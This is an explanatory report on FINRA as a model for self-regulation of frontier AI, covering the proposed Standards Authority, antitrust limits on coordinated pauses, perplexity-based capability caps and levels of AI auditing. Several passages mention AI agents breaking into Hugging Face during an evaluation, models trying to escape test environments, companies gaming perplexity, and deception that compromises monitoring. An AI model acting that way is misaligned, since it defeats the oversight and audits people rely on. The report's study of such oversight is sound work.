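The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit funded mainly by the brokers it oversees. It is the model for recent proposals to let frontier AI developers regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules for about 3,200 firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them, inspects the firms, and punishes those that break the rules. A brokerage that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the American public, whereas a chemical company that left Responsible Care could go on making chemicals.

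### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 to police the securities markets. The exchanges already had their own rules, but thousands of dealers traded outside the exchanges. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed these dealers to form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered the following year.

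At first, dealers could stay out of the association, though members could deny them the discounts that members gave one another. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for most firms dealing with the public. In 2007 the association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms, and the combined body became FINRA.

The SEC kept a great deal of control. It registers brokers, can prosecute them itself, and examines FINRA's budget, governance and pay. FINRA must file its rule changes and new fees with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews how well the SEC oversees FINRA, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

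In June 2026 FINRA's board had 12 public members, 10 industry members, and the chief executive. The industry members included executives of J.P. Morgan and Robinhood, and an industry member chaired the board. Several of the public members had spent their careers close to the firms FINRA regulates. One was a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler, another was a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley, and two more had run the SEC division that oversees trading. Their experience gave the board expertise, but it also made the board less independent of the industry than its public majority suggests.

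FINRA had about 3,700 employees at the end of 2025, roughly ten times as many as the nuclear industry's INPO, and operating revenue of almost $1.7 billion that year.

### From examination to punishment

In 2025, FINRA carried out 970 examinations of firms that its analysts had judged risky, about one for every three member firms. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by complaints, tips or suspicious trading.

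If examiners find a serious breach, they can refer it to FINRA's enforcement department. Many firms settle by signing a letter in which they accept a penalty and give up their right to a hearing. Otherwise the department files a complaint, and the case goes to a panel, usually made up of a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people from the industry. The loser can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee that includes people from inside and outside the industry. A broker who loses there can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

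FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or order it to repay customers. It can also bar individuals from working for any member firm. It can't send anyone to prison, so it passes suspected crimes to the authorities. In 2025 it referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

The table's figures for 2020 to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, and those for 2025 come from its annual report. The two sources may count some cases differently.

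| Year | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | People barred | People suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 2 | 246 | 375 |
| 2021 | 1 | 3 | 269 | 386 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 | 227 | 328 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 178 | 257 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 182 | 354 |
| 2025 | 1 | 4 | 187 | 235 |

FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. It also ordered firms and individuals to repay $17.1 million to customers. FINRA rarely expels firms and punishes individuals far more often, but the 187 people it barred in 2025 were only about 3 in every 10,000 registered.

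### Offenders who stay in the industry

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records on a free website called BrokerCheck. Economists have used these records to study misconduct, but they could not do similar research with INPO's grades because those are secret.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that the share was above 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with a record had offended more than once. An earlier version of the paper, which covers 2005 to 2015, reports that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

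Employers do punish misconduct, since about half of the advisers lost their jobs afterwards. But Egan and colleagues found that 44% of these were working in financial services again within a year. Counting the half who kept their jobs, roughly seven in ten offenders were still in the industry a year later.

Firms that hired brokers with misconduct records tended to have worse records themselves. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms in effect specialise in misconduct and serve customers who don't know how to check a broker's history, while others use a clean reputation to attract better-informed customers. Publishing the records evidently does not protect people who don't read them. Misconduct was more common in counties with low education levels, many elderly residents and high incomes.

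The 7% figure is an imprecise measure of misconduct. It includes customer disputes that ended in a settlement, and a firm may settle a weak claim because fighting it would cost more. It also misses any misconduct that nobody discovered. As with INPO, there are no comparable non-members to show how brokers would behave without FINRA. The rehiring figures are stronger evidence against FINRA, because it has the power to keep offenders out and evidently did not use it in most of these cases.

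### The power to restrict risky firms

FINRA's Rule 4111 targets firms that employ many such brokers. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2020), which set out FINRA's proposal, cited Egan and colleagues as evidence that past disciplinary events predict new ones.

FINRA applies the rule to every member as of 1 June each year. It counts six kinds of warning sign, such as proven offences by the firm or its staff, pending cases, and staff who came from firms that FINRA had expelled. It divides each count by the number of people registered with the firm and compares the result with a threshold for firms of that size. A firm has to reach at least two thresholds before FINRA considers restricting it, and pending cases alone are not enough.

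In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC* (2026), for example, Spartan had 110 registered people and 12 pending events, or 0.109 events per person, more than double the threshold of 0.05. FINRA's staff found that Spartan had also reached the threshold for employees from expelled firms.

A firm that meets the criteria for the first time has 30 business days to get back below the thresholds by cutting staff. If it doesn't, and can't persuade FINRA that it poses less risk than the criteria indicate, FINRA can label it a "restricted firm" and make it lock away cash or securities in a special account. FINRA wants the deposit to be large enough to change the firm's behaviour, but not so large that it puts the firm out of business.

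The rule had a slow start. FINRA made its first calculations as of June 2022, and a year later it gained the power to show the label on BrokerCheck. Rozen reports in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* that SLCG Economic Consulting, which supplies expert witnesses, then searched the records of nearly 3,400 active firms and 12,500 inactive ones and found none with the label. Hugh Berkson, a lawyer who represents investors, said the rule was well intended but that its implementation "leaves a lot to be desired". A FINRA spokesperson declined to say whether FINRA had restricted any firm, but said its evaluations were continuing.

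The rule may still have had an effect, because a firm can avoid the label by dismissing people, as Spartan did in an earlier year. But an investor looking at BrokerCheck would have learned nothing from the rule in its first year of public labels.

FINRA is now using the power. In June 2026 one of its hearing officers approved a $133,000 deposit in *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026). The next month another officer declined to approve a $1.851 million deposit for Spartan and sent the case back to FINRA's staff to reconsider. FINRA has also expelled Reid & Rudiger and barred its two founders for excessive trading in customers' accounts, according to FINRA's *News Releases & Statements*.

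### Are the penalties too light?

Critics also argue that FINRA's fines are too low to worry large firms. Fines in 2025 came to about $23,000 per member. Only ten reached $1 million, down from 15 the year before, according to an analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. In 2025 FINRA's board also approved $150 million in rebates to members, about twice what FINRA imposed in fines. The rebates followed a year in which heavy trading had increased fee income, and were not refunds of fines, but the comparison gives an idea of how little the fines cost the industry as a whole.

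These totals don't show whether the fines deter misconduct, because they leave out what firms gained from their offences and how many offences FINRA missed. Being barred from the industry may also deter an individual broker much more than a fine deters the employer.

FINRA replies that it sets each fine according to the facts and its published guidelines, has no target for the total, and puts repaying customers first. Its operating budget assumes it will collect no fines, and FINRA does not base pay on them. This removes one reason to fine firms too heavily, but it does not make fines heavier. FINRA also points out that its statistics on formal cases leave out many investigations it resolved informally.

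Small firms have the opposite complaint. Their executives say privately that FINRA picks on them because they lack the resources to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026).

FINRA took 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2024, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The number of member firms fell by about 6%, to 3,184, so a smaller industry explains only part of the drop. Brian Rubin, a partner at Eversheds Sutherland, sees a shift towards fixing problems instead of punishing them, at least in less severe cases (Chief Investment Officer, *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*).

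FINRA has made this shift part of FINRA Forward, a reform programme that began in 2025. It has expanded a scheme that lets firms correct possible systemic problems early and informally. It is reviewing its rules to remove unnecessary burdens, and has added a programme to detect cyberattacks and failures at firms' suppliers. It has also merged its enforcement and supervision departments and cut its staff by about 500.

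Informal correction may well fix a faulty system sooner than a two-year disciplinary case would. But it usually leaves no record on BrokerCheck, so if FINRA relies on it heavily, investors and researchers will find it harder to tell which firms keep making the same mistakes.

### Who may expel a firm?

The US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to a private body. Under the private non-delegation doctrine, such a body may help a public agency regulate, but the agency must stay in charge. The brokerage Alpine Securities has used this doctrine to challenge FINRA.

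FINRA accuses Alpine of taking more than $54 million from its clients by charging excessive fees and seizing their securities without permission. In 2022 it ordered Alpine's expulsion and told it to stop the conduct. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which then opened a second, faster proceeding, accusing Alpine of disobeying the order to stop. If Alpine lost the second proceeding, FINRA could expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

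Alpine and an affiliated firm sued in October 2022. They argued that FINRA's hearing officers and board members exercise government power, so the President should be able to appoint and remove them. They also argued that if FINRA was instead a private body, Congress and the SEC had no right to give it such power.

In *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine through its expedited procedure until the SEC had reviewed the merits or the time for requesting a review had run out. Because brokers must belong to FINRA, an expelled firm could be ruined before the SEC had a chance to overrule the decision. The court let the rest of the proceeding continue and left the larger constitutional questions to the lower court.

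Alpine asked the Supreme Court to stop the whole proceeding. The Trump administration backed FINRA, and in June 2025 the justices declined to hear the case. That month FINRA proposed to delay expulsions of firms, and some similar decisions, to allow for SEC review. Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial* notes that the change appears to protect only firms. Individuals, whose careers can end if they are barred, would not get the same automatic delay.

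In April 2026 federal district judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's remaining claims. She held that FINRA is properly subordinate to the SEC and that, because it is a private body, the rules on appointing and removing government officials don't apply to it. She did not decide whether firms facing FINRA's penalties are entitled to a jury, because that claim must go directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine has appealed, and other brokers have brought similar suits, so the limit could still change.

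SEC review protects firms from mistaken expulsion, but it is slow. FINRA's appeal council upheld Alpine's original expulsion in March 2025 and put it on hold pending SEC review, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities* (2025). The SEC's *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time* (2025) shows that the two sides were still filing their arguments that December, more than three years after the lawsuit began. If FINRA's accusations are right, customers were exposed to a dishonest firm throughout. A regulator copying this arrangement would need a way to restrict dangerous conduct during a review.

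A voluntary association would probably not face this constitutional problem. It could expel a member the same day, but the company could keep selling its products. Federal law makes FINRA membership a condition of doing business, which is why firms fear expulsion and why expulsions need public review. An AI body could copy FINRA's board, examiners and hearing panels, but its rulings would carry much less force without compulsory membership and a public agency overseeing it.

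## The plan for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an AI regulator like FINRA. His proposal led Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to plan a body of their own, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had not announced its launch by early December.

### From an executive order to a private plan

The US government intervened twice that summer in the release of frontier models, without a settled procedure. In June, an export-control order led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company negotiated for two and a half weeks to restore them. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. Hassabis called the action against Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

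An executive order that June was milder. It called for the government to review new frontier models for 30 days before release but let developers refuse. Officials had reportedly considered 90 days, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A company that volunteered for a longer review than its rivals would have given those rivals a head start.

Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July, after months of briefing the administration, other AI companies and European officials. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and AI companies would help set its standards. It was unclear what the regulator would test, who would fund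 it, and how the SEC, which polices securities markets, would oversee AI companies.

The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's summary of The Information's reporting. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. 李 reports that by the end of the summer the White House had in effect shelved a draft order to create the regulator.

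Representatives of the three companies had been meeting regularly since July. According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, they were already discussing a standards body when Dario Amodei publicly urged AI companies on 12 September to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later. Much of this history comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks, but it suggests that the companies gave up on federal oversight because they could not get it.

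### How Hassabis's body would work

The process Hassabis sets out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* starts with deciding which models to cover. The body would choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and a model that reached certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class". This would apply to models from any country, including models whose weights anyone can download. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would update the benchmarks as AI improved.

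At first, developers would voluntarily submit a frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Because the plan says "up to" 30 days, a developer could apparently submit its model just three days before release and still be taking part.

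The developers would help design the tests at first, but Hassabis wants the body to later write its own and keep them hidden. A company that knows the questions in a biological weapons test could train its model to refuse those questions but still answer similar ones. Hiding the questions would make this much harder, though the body would also have to stop companies from learning them during testing.

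Once the reviews had proved reliable, developers would have to pass one before deploying a frontier model in the United States. Losing access to American customers would hurt a developer far more than expulsion from an association. The threat would be less effective against open models, because the government could stop American cloud companies from hosting a foreign model that had failed its review but would struggle to stop people downloading it from abroad.

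The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis does not say who would make that decision or how the body would know that every laboratory had complied.

Industry would provide most of the money, because expert testers and large-scale computing are expensive. Hassabis told Axios that most of the board should be independent, and that it should include representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, as well as winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He wanted the body to open before the end of 2026.

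A review of finished models would have come too late to catch OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face during an evaluation. To catch this kind of failure, Hassabis's body would need access during development or reliable reports from inside the companies.

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning

The companies' plan keeps the emphasis on testing but leaves out the agency and the legal power to keep a model off the market.

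| | Hassabis's proposal | The Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Yes | None |
| Models covered | All that reach the benchmark thresholds | Thresholds not yet set; Meta and many open-model developers probably outside the first round |
| Testing before release | The body reviews the model | Support for outside testers; the body's own role undecided |
| After release | Developers work with the body to fix critical flaws | Rules for reporting safety and security incidents |
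| Penalty for failure | Eventually, no deployment in the United States | Not defined |

李 reports that the Standards Authority would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises. This could be its most useful early task, since auditors under the White House accord lack a common standard and the authority could supply one. Its planned system of credentials could also help companies find qualified auditors. But if the authority does not open until 2027, it will miss the accord's December deadline for hiring auditors.

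Rules on incident reporting would have to set a reporting deadline and define an incident. Without a shared definition, a company that reports every attempt by a model to escape its test environment would look more dangerous than one that reports only successful escapes. Companies would also need to know who receives the reports. Reports sent only to other members could help them fix a shared flaw but would not help a government decide whether to intervene.

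Members of the working group disagree about whether the authority should run tests itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members think its resources may be too small for increasingly complex tests and want the authority to add to them. That could produce more evidence if the two bodies share results. It could also give a company two verdicts on the same model, and the company would be tempted to publicise the better one.

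The group has discussed several well-known people for senior posts, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who led White House science policy under President Biden. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but Christiano would help set rules for a company connected with that foundation, and Barnes's organisation might need the authority's approval to audit its members. The companies had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

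The authority's penalties are still undefined, but a private body can set penalties by contract. Members could put down a deposit that they would forfeit for a serious breach, or agree in advance to let the body publish findings against them.

### Independence, access, secrecy and measurement

In July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the FINRA model could work, but that its success would depend on design choices Hassabis and the administration had yet to make. Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, Tabassi had advised the government's standards institute on AI, and Duffy directs an AI programme at the Council.

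Nguyen and colleagues worry most about money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the resulting scandal destroyed much of the public's trust in ratings. They also warn that even a board with a public majority, like FINRA's, can suffer "composition drift", in which the outsiders' interests gradually bring them closer to the companies.

They propose that no one who defines what "safe" or "tested" means should take money from AI companies. Industry could pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium. This division is practical because writing a standard costs far less than running thousands of tests on a large model, so a foundation or a modest public grant could pay for the standard. Neither Hassabis nor the three companies have proposed this separation, and Hassabis expects industry to fund most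 of the body's work.

Companies currently give evaluators access to their models voluntarily and under confidentiality agreements, and they decide for each release what an evaluator may see. Members of the Standards Authority could sign contracts that guarantee access, which would be an improvement even without a law. But a company could still resign before a review it wanted to avoid, so the contracts would need to keep its obligations in force for some time after it left.

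The need for secrecy would make an AI body harder to run than FINRA. A test might reveal a new way to attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for foreign spies. If security agencies controlled the body, the public might learn very little about its work. If they had no part in it, the body might miss dangerous abilities until a foreign government found them. Hassabis's proposal at least includes the National Laboratories, which have experience handling secrets. A private authority would have to agree with the government on how to handle sensitive findings.

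Measurement may be the hardest of these problems to solve with better governance, because the science is immature. AI models quickly outgrow benchmarks, and published scores often lack margins of error. Hassabis proposes revising the tests perhaps every quarter, which would help with outdated benchmarks. The body would also need a rule for when an updated model needs another review.

### Objections to the plan

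Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reports. FINRA's record supports him in one respect, because its power over brokers depends on federal law. The plan's defenders can answer that no federal regulator for frontier AI was coming soon, and that a government agency could later take over testing standards written now. This argument supports starting the work but does little to justify giving the companies permanent control over it.

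Developers of open models fear that the rules will keep them out of the market. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. A start-up would have to hire people with those skills and contacts. A review that cost $5 million, for example, would be a negligible expense for Google but might equal a small laboratory's payroll for a year. Critics also suspect that the largest companies will write tests that suit their own products.

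Hassabis's answer is to exempt models below the frontier and include open-source representatives on the board. The exemption should protect most small developers. It would do much less for a developer about to catch up with the leaders, because that developer would face the full cost of review just as it became a serious competitor. The body could reduce this problem by basing fees on revenue and letting smaller developers use its testing equipment for free.

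Open models also pose a technical difficulty. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can add a safeguard after release or withdraw the model. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone with a copy can keep running the model and remove many of its safeguards. A fair rule might therefore require more evidence of safety before an open release. Open-model developers would be less likely to see such a rule as protection for the leading companies if companies selling rival models did not decide how much evidence was enough.

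Others want the government to decide how much danger is acceptable. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a federal regulator set minimum safety standards, drawing on industry practice, the government's technical analysis and independent research. The regulator could raise these standards but never lower them. If the standards did not keep up with a threat, the government could use emergency powers, subject to prompt court review. The whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

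Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called for the government to have the power to block releases. Three months later, his company was helping to plan the Standards Authority, which would not have that power. The two positions are compatible if he sees the Authority as a temporary measure.

Critics of proposals like ARI's usually argue that agencies are slow and that requiring approvals will help China catch up. When the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July, David Sacks, the President's adviser, made the second argument, blaming America for "tying itself in knots". Speed is a good reason to let specialists design and update the tests, but it does not explain why companies should choose the level of risk that everyone else has to bear. A government could set that level, for example by ruling out any model that gives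 a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and leave the details of testing to the standards body.

### When competitors agree to be careful

American antitrust law may limit what the Standards Authority can do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to restrict output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts will not consider any justification for them.

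An agreement among AI companies to delay their models could look very much like an antitrust violation. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the risk depends on how the companies arrange the delay. If each company pauses on its own under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute, but each will hesitate to go first. If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court may treat it as automatically illegal ("per se"). It is easier to defend an arrangement in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, but this is still risky because one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

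A written commitment, notices to competitors, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but they are also good evidence of an agreement, which makes the pause easier to attack in court. Without them, a pause would carry less legal risk for the companies but would be much less likely to hold.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But few companies would want to test this in a lawsuit where losing would mean paying triple damages.

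Bodies that write standards have more protection from US antitrust law than companies that agree to pause. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must apply the rule of reason to such a body's standards work, and a body that has notified the government of that work owes only actual damages if it loses an antitrust case. The body must operate openly, balance the interests of those affected, allow appeals and work by consensus, so a group run by three companies might not qualify. The Act does not protect the body's members, who can still face triple damages for misusing the body.

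Members have misused standards bodies before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against approving a plastic rival, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court denied the steel company in the case immunity from antitrust law. Open-model developers who fear a biased benchmark therefore have some legal recourse, though a lawsuit would probably outlast the useful life of an AI model.

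Federal oversight could have given the companies stronger protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange members' fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. An AI body would probably need a similar law, and an executive order putting it under the SEC might not have been enough.

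Antitrust worries are already affecting safety work. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that its members had discussed how to detect rivals copying their models, but not how to counter it. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of lawsuits may also deter joint safety tests and shared research. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked for explicit protection for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, had sounded more cautious in April, saying he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies to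 break the law on information sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

New guidelines would not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing, so some supporters want Congress to act. On 23 July, two senators and two representatives, split evenly between the parties, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to a Just Security article by people who had advised the sponsors, the bill would protect companies that share information, help one another or coordinate delays to address certain dangers. These include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft by hostile states and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system.

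A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove it had acted in good faith and solely to address one of those dangers. It would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay, and a court could stop a delay that was likely to make matters worse. These conditions should deter companies from using safety as an excuse to keep prices high. Companies would still face some legal risk, because they could only be certain that the exemption covered their conduct after defending it in court.

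### An agreed limit on capability

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

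The laboratories would need a common measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a passage has three words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the passage better.

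Perplexity is a useful measure because it is a single number, an auditor can calculate it with little computation, and a model cannot lower it on unseen text by memorising answers. The companies would have to use the same hidden text. They would also need the same unit of length, because their models divide words into different pieces. They could then agree, for example, that no company would train a model with a score below 3 until it had shown that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can monitor models.

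Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

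Kaplan's last point is particularly damaging because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks such as finding software flaws without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. Two models could both have a perplexity of 4 even though only one could hack into a bank. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its model more dangerous while honouring the agreement. A company might also deliberately make its model worse at predicting the kind of text in the test. Perplexity could still serve as an early warning alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities, but it would make a poor limit by itself.

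The exchange led two competitors to publish figures on the same measure within two weeks, which lets outsiders compare them. But each company calculated its own score, and OpenAI has not said who would check the scores under an agreement, where the first limit should be, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Answering those questions would immediately raise a legal problem. If rivals agreed by contract not to build models above a certain ability, they would be restricting output, and the agreement might also suit a company that was struggling to keep up. The bill before Congress could cover a limit meant to keep AI under human oversight, provided the companies notified the Justice Department. It would be less likely to cover a limit meant only to give society time to adjust. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds,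 because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Altman and Brockman themselves write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which is hard to square with letting laboratories decide by agreement.

### A stock exchange's safety rules

American stock exchanges, which are SROs under federal law, already have some of the legal powers that the Standards Authority lacks. They set rules for the companies they list, file those rules with the SEC, and can delist a company that breaks them. One exchange, the Long-Term Stock Exchange, has filed listing standards on AI safety.

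The timing is favourable because OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered going public. A company preparing to do so has to answer detailed questions from lawyers and investors anyway, and may accept safety conditions that it would resist later. But exchanges compete for listings, so one with unusually strict rules may attract fewer companies. Google's parent company already trades on Nasdaq and has no need to move.

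Congress dealt with this problem in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals. The act directed the SEC to make every national exchange require its listed companies to have an independent audit committee on their boards, so companies could not avoid the rule by changing exchanges. A similar law could require listed AI developers to have the independent safety committee described in the White House accord. It would not cover private developers, and delisting a company would hurt its shareholders without stopping it from training a dangerous model.

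## Independent auditors of AI companies

Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and the planned Standards Authority would issue credentials to such auditors. The profession barely exists, and Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for developing it. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the field's growth. Still, they openly acknowledge that most audits can rule out very little.

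### What an auditor examines

The auditors in this plan would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would cover deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a misleading picture of the company's risks. Suppose an auditor tests a company's public chatbot and finds it safe. The company may run a more capable research model internally, with fewer safeguards. Its engineers may loosen one of the chatbot's filters a week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still do harm when it has software tools and hours to work unsupervised.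 If the model's weights are stored on a poorly secured server, a thief can copy them and run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

Auditors need access to a company's computing records and staff as well as its models. The records can reveal a large training run that the company didn't disclose, and interviews with staff can reveal an undocumented habit of cutting corners.

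Auditors also need to choose their own tests, because a company could pick ones its model passes. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent, so that the questions stay hidden. Auditors could also put distinctive data in a test to check later whether a model had trained on it. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

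### Four levels of assurance

The table sets out the four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose. They stress that the costs are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, plus selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
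| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, training and testing records, staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; a favourable result picked from many | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
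| 4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Everything, including hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, an auditor might report that it spent three weeks testing a system and found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor would also rerun some of the company's own tests and confirm that customers are getting the same model it examined. It could then catch a company that had run a test ten times and published only the best score.

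Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 if large investments began soon. They designed level 4 partly with treaties in mind, because a government that relies on a rival's promise needs evidence that holds up even if the rival tries hard to cheat.

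The White House accord does not specify a level, so a company could apparently comply with a level 1 audit. That would be better than no audit, but it would rely heavily on what the company chose to tell the auditor.

### Who checks the auditors?

Financial auditing shows why auditors need supervision. The energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard both collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects audit firms under the SEC's supervision. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. A second auditor could test an audit's quality by repeating it with the same access. Several governments could each appoint members of the board, which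 would make its findings easier to accept abroad.

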